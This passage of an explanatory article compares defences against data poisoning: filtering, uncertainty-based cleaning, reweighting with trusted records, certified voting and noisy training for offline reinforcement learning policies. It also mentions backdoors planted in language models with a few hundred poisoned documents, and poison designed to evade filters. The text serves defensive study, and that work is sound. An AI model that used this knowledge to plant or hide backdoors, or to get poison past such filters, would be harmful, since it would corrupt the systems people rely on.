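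They measured a defence by how much it reduced the test error compared with an unprotected model, so a negative result means the defence increased the error. Against the most aggressive attack, some defences helped only while poison made up less than about 15% of the data, and increased the error beyond that. Against the stealthiest attack, most defences did more harm than good. That attack does relatively little damage to an unprotected model, so the harm from losing good records can easily outweigh the benefit of removing poison.

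Part of the harm probably comes from the filters' settings. The experimenters set them to reject 40% of all records because the tests went up to 45% poison. When only 5% of the data was poisoned, at least seven in eight rejected records were clean. Developers could choose a better setting if they knew the true fraction of poison, but in practice they don't.

Filtering can fail even with the right setting. In an artificial example, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave TRIM the exact number of poisoned records, and it still began to miss some once they made up about 24% of the data. The likely reason, as in the table above, is that with enough poison the model fits the false records better than many of the true ones, so a filter based on the model's errors removes the wrong records.

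The filters generally performed even worse with small neural networks. This is a concern for learned policies, which usually have many more parameters and can fit false records more closely.

### Using the model's uncertainty

BayesClean, the defence that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues proposed, does not fix the number of records to remove. It uses Bayesian regression, which gives each prediction a standard deviation σ as well as a value:

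$$\sigma^2 = \text{estimated noise in the data} + \text{uncertainty about the weights}$$

BayesClean accepts records within 0.5 standard deviations (σ) of the prediction, flags those between 0.5σ and 1.5σ away for inspection, and rejects the rest. Poisoned records that conflict with the clean data worsen the fit and raise the noise estimate, which increases σ. The developer doesn't need a trusted set or an estimate of the poisoned fraction.

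In the example with 30 poison records, the outer limit of 1.5 standard deviations would reject every record at 20 and none at 2. The estimates would be 1 and 1.3 respectively, so the filter would repair the damage from the obvious attack without making the subtle one worse.

The experiments were stricter because they also rejected the flagged records. If clean errors follow a bell curve with the estimated standard deviation, a band of half a standard deviation on each side contains only 38% of the clean records. A developer who inspected the flagged records by hand could keep many more, but inspection takes time when there are thousands of them.

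In the artificial example, BayesClean removed the poison when it made up 20%, 24% and 30% of the data. On the real datasets, it beat most other defences once poison exceeded roughly 20% to 30% of the data, including when the poison was designed to be hard to detect. With less poison and aggressive attacks, it performed about as well as the others. It was competitive in most neural network tests, although some defences did more harm than good in those tests.

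BayesClean may do less well against an adversary who knows how it works. The adversary in these tests did not design the poison to get past it. Koh and colleagues took the filters into account when they designed their attacks, which is why those attacks did so much damage.

### Choosing a weight for every record

Reweighting uses the mathematics of the strongest attacks for defence. The developer gives each training record a weight v_i between 0 and 1, trains the model with those weights, and chooses the weights that give the lowest loss on a trusted set:

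$$\min_{v} \; L_{\text{out}}\big(D_{\text{trusted}},\, \hat\theta(v)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\theta(v) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i v_i\, \ell_i(\theta)$$

Researchers call this data hypercleaning. The hypergradient for one weight has almost the same form as the one that an adversary uses:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{out}}}{\partial v_i} = -\,\nabla \ell_i^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L_{\text{out}}$$

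If this number is positive, giving record i more weight would raise the trusted loss, so the developer lowers its weight. Because the weight depends on this effect rather than on how unusual the record looks, the method can keep a strange record that improves predictions and discard an ordinary-looking one that worsens them.

The 99-record example shows what this adds to a penalty. No λ could repair the damage from the poison record at x = 10 and y = −10, but with a weight v on that record, the slope becomes

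$$w = \frac{99 - 100v}{99 + 100v}$$

A single trusted record with x = 1 and y = 1 is enough to show that v should be 0. The slope is then 1, and the error disappears.

Reweighting can also solve the problem of the car in fog, where ten records show the car stopping and ten show it going. Given a few trusted records of driving in fog, it would lower the weight of whichever ten are false.

DUTI, short for Debugging Using Trusted Items, looks for false labels instead of setting weights. It searches for the smallest set of label changes that would make the trained model predict the trusted records correctly, then flags the records whose labels it would change. This is also a bilevel problem, because each proposed set of changes leads to a different trained model. An expert can check the flagged records before anyone deletes them.

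Carnerero-Cano and colleagues included DUTI in their comparison. It generally did well but performed poorly on Boston Housing, the smallest dataset, where it had only eight trusted records for a model with 13 inputs. It had 48 to 296 trusted records on the other datasets. The small trusted set may explain the poor result, but they did not test this by varying its size.

### What can go wrong with the trusted set

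Reweighting tunes a separate weight for every training record, whereas a penalty has only one number to tune. With thousands of weights and a few dozen trusted records, many choices of weights can give a low loss on those trusted records, and some of them discard useful data. The developer can limit this by penalising weights far from 1, but then has to choose the strength of that penalty too.

The trusted set also has to cover the situations that the adversary targets. In the fog example, one clean record in nine comes from a foggy road. Eight trusted records chosen at random would include no fog about 39% of the time, and the trusted loss would then not distinguish between stopping and going in fog. For a situation that occurs once in 1,000 records, the developer would need about 3,000 trusted records for a 95% chance of including it at least once.

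An error in the trusted set can do more harm than the same error in the training data. If the only trusted record of driving in fog shows the car going when it should stop, reweighting will discard the ten correct training records and keep the ten false ones. Training on all 20 would at least have kept the correct records alongside the false ones.

Reweighting requires a lot of computation because every change to the record weights leads to a different trained model. Reverse-mode differentiation can calculate the hypergradients for all the record weights in one backward pass, so the number of parameters is a bigger obstacle than the number of records. For a language model with 8 billion parameters trained for 1,000 steps, storing the parameters at every step would take 32 terabytes at four bytes per parameter.

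Choosing one weight for each supplier of data, instead of one for each record, reduces the number of weights. A company with logs from 20 robot operators would have only 20 weights to tune, and could tune them more reliably on a small trusted set. But giving a low weight to an operator whose log contained some poison would also discount that operator's good records. As with tuning λ, a policy's low loss on trusted actions does not guarantee a high return.

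### How many poisoned trajectories a vote can tolerate

Voting requires no trusted records. Suppose a developer divides a log into 100 parts, trains a policy on each, and lets the policies vote on every action. In one state, 70 vote to brake and 30 to continue. A fixed rule assigns each trajectory to a part using only the trajectory's own contents, so adding a trajectory can affect only one policy.

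In the worst case, one false trajectory controls the policy that trains on it. Nineteen added trajectories could therefore change a vote of 70 to 30 for braking into 51 to 49, and the car would still brake. A twentieth could produce a tie. This gives the developer a certificate, which is a proof that poisoning up to a stated amount, here nineteen added trajectories, cannot change the result.

Replacing a trajectory can change two policies instead of one, because the new trajectory may land in a different part of the data from the old one. The same vote therefore tolerates only nine replacements.

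This certificate holds for any learner and any kind of false record, including one that plants a backdoor. A penalty gives a comparable guarantee only for simple models, such as logistic regression with bounded inputs. But the certificate only proves that the poison did not change the action, which may be bad even if all the policies were trained on clean data.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) applied this method to offline reinforcement learning in *COPA*. They tested it on two Atari games, Freeway and Breakout, and on Highway, a driving simulation. The table shows results averaged over 20 episodes for DQN, a standard learner that estimates action values. The last column gives the number of added or removed trajectories, averaged over all the decisions in an episode.

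| Task | Return, one policy trained on all data | Return, vote of 50 policies | Return, votes pooled over four steps | Trajectories tolerated by the vote of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.00 | 10.95 | 11.65 | 16.8 |
| Breakout | 97.60 | 60.25 | 14.95 | 2.1 |
| Highway | 28.90 | 29.05 | 13.43 | 7.2 |

Voting barely lowered the return in Highway and lowered it by about 9% in Freeway. In Breakout it lowered the return by 38%, though this figure is uncertain because the single policy's scores varied so much between episodes. Breakout also had the weakest certificates, because the policies disagreed more often about where to move the paddle.

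Pooling votes from several recent steps can make a close decision harder to change. In an example by Wu and colleagues, six policies split three against three in the current state, so one changed vote would decide the action. Over the last seven states, the vote is 36 to 6, and the chosen action stays the same even if an adversary controls two of the policies. Pooling suits Freeway, where the best action is usually to keep moving forward. In Breakout and Highway, the right action changes quickly, and votes from earlier steps delayed the response.

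Wu and colleagues also certified the total reward. They worked out which actions a given number of poisoned trajectories could cause, followed every resulting sequence, and took the lowest total reward as the guarantee. The number of sequences grows so quickly that they had to limit episodes to 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout. The calculation requires an environment in which the same action always has the same outcome, so it can't be used for most real robots.

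### Certificates from noisy training

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed those restrictions with differential privacy, a technique for keeping a trained model from revealing too much about any one record. Training limits each record's contribution to an update and adds random noise. The developer trains 50 policies this way and lets them vote. One form of the guarantee is

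$$J_{\text{poisoned}} \;\ge\; e^{-c}\,\big(J_{\text{clean}} - b\,\delta\big)$$

where J is the expected return, b is the largest possible return and δ is a small allowance for rare failures. The number c grows with the amount of poison and shrinks as the developer adds noise. If δ is negligible, c = 0.5 guarantees 61% of the clean return and c = 0.69 guarantees half.

The table compares this method with the simple vote, again for DQN. Liu and colleagues used different training logs from the 2022 study, so the returns in the two tables are not comparable. The noise levels were 1, 2 and 3 for Freeway, and 1, 1.5 and 2 for Breakout.

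| Defence | Freeway, return | Freeway, trajectories tolerated | Breakout, return | Breakout, trajectories tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise, no certificate | 20.1 | – | 385.4 | – |
| COPA, vote of 50 | 16.4 | 10.1 | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Low noise | 16.9 | 32.6 | 366.6 | 3.2 |
| Medium noise | 16.6 | 58.7 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| High noise | 16.0 | 102.4 | 268.4 | 16.9 |

At a similar loss of return, medium noise tolerated almost six times as many corrupted trajectories as COPA in Freeway, but only slightly more in Breakout. High noise reduced the return by 20% in Freeway and 30% in Breakout. The loss also depended on the learning algorithm. For C51, which estimates a range of possible returns for each action, high noise cut the Breakout return from 389.3 to 102.7.

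On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the three noise levels lowered the return from 96.5 to 90.5, 87.0 and 83.4. COPA cannot handle this task because its policies vote on a short list of actions, and the robot chooses from a continuous range of movements.

Liu and colleagues report that their method guarantees at least half the return in Freeway with 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. In Breakout, the figures are 2.05% and 0.0075%. Comparing these fractions exaggerates the improvement because the logs differ greatly in size. In Freeway, 7.17% of their 976 trajectories is about 70, while 0.008% of COPA's 121,892 is about ten. The new method therefore tolerates about seven times as many poisoned trajectories in Freeway, although the fractions differ by a factor of about 900.

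The same problem affects any vote. Fifty policies cannot certify a decision against more than 25 changed trajectories, whether the log contains a thousand or a million. A larger log therefore lowers the certified fraction unless the developer also splits it into more parts.

### What voting costs

Running 50 policies takes longer than running one. A Freeway episode took 79 seconds with a version of COPA that adjusts the number of pooled steps, and 2.5 seconds with a single policy. A robot that has to react within milliseconds may not have the computing power to run so many policies.

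Dividing the log also reduces the range of situations each policy is trained on. If only 20 trajectories show a recovery from a skid, at least 80 of 100 policies are trained without one, and those policies will decide the vote when the car skids. Voting can therefore suppress rare good behaviour, as a strong penalty can.

In practice, voting may protect against more poison than the certificate covers, because one false trajectory is rarely enough to control a policy. In the gibberish experiments on language models, 100 poisoned documents failed to install the backdoor and 250 succeeded. If a developer divided the text into 50 parts, 250 documents would put an average of five in each. If every model still needed 250 to learn the backdoor, the adversary would have to supply 6,500 to control 26 of the 50 models. But each model would learn from only a fiftieth of the text, and the developer would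 have to run all 50 to answer a request.

### Combining these defences with regularisation

In theory, filtering and a penalty should complement each other. In penalised logistic regression, poison can move the weights by at most εG/λ, where G is the largest gradient of any permitted record. If a filter halves G by excluding extreme inputs and the developer doubles λ, this limit falls to a quarter of its original value.

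But Koh and colleagues warn that stronger L2 regularisation can make a filtered model more vulnerable to attack. The 99-record example shows one way this could happen. Suppose the adversary adds a record with x = 1 and y = 0, and the filter removes the record with the largest error.

| λ | Fitted slope | Error on each clean record | Error on the poison record | Record removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
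| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | Poison |
| 100 | 0.495 | 0.505 | 0.495 | Clean |

The penalty pulls the model away from the clean records, so they appear to fit worse than the false one. A developer can avoid this by filtering with a lightly penalised model and applying the stronger penalty only when training the final model. That would not stop an adversary who designs the poison to fit well from the start.

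The 2026 regression study by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues does not show how well a filter and a penalty work together. They describe the learner as ridge regression, but they set the penalty strength λ to 0 in the experiments because cross-validation on clean data had chosen a value too small to matter. Their earlier work found that the useful value of λ rises under attack, so a filter followed by a retuned penalty might have done better than either alone.

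Combining votes with noisy training gives the clearest measured benefit. The noise acts as regularisation by limiting what a policy can learn from any one record. In Freeway, the medium noise level tolerated 58.7 poisoned trajectories per decision, compared with 10.1 for COPA's vote without noise, and gave a slightly higher return. In Breakout, the number tolerated rose only from 6.6 to 7.6, and the return was about 1.5% lower than COPA's.
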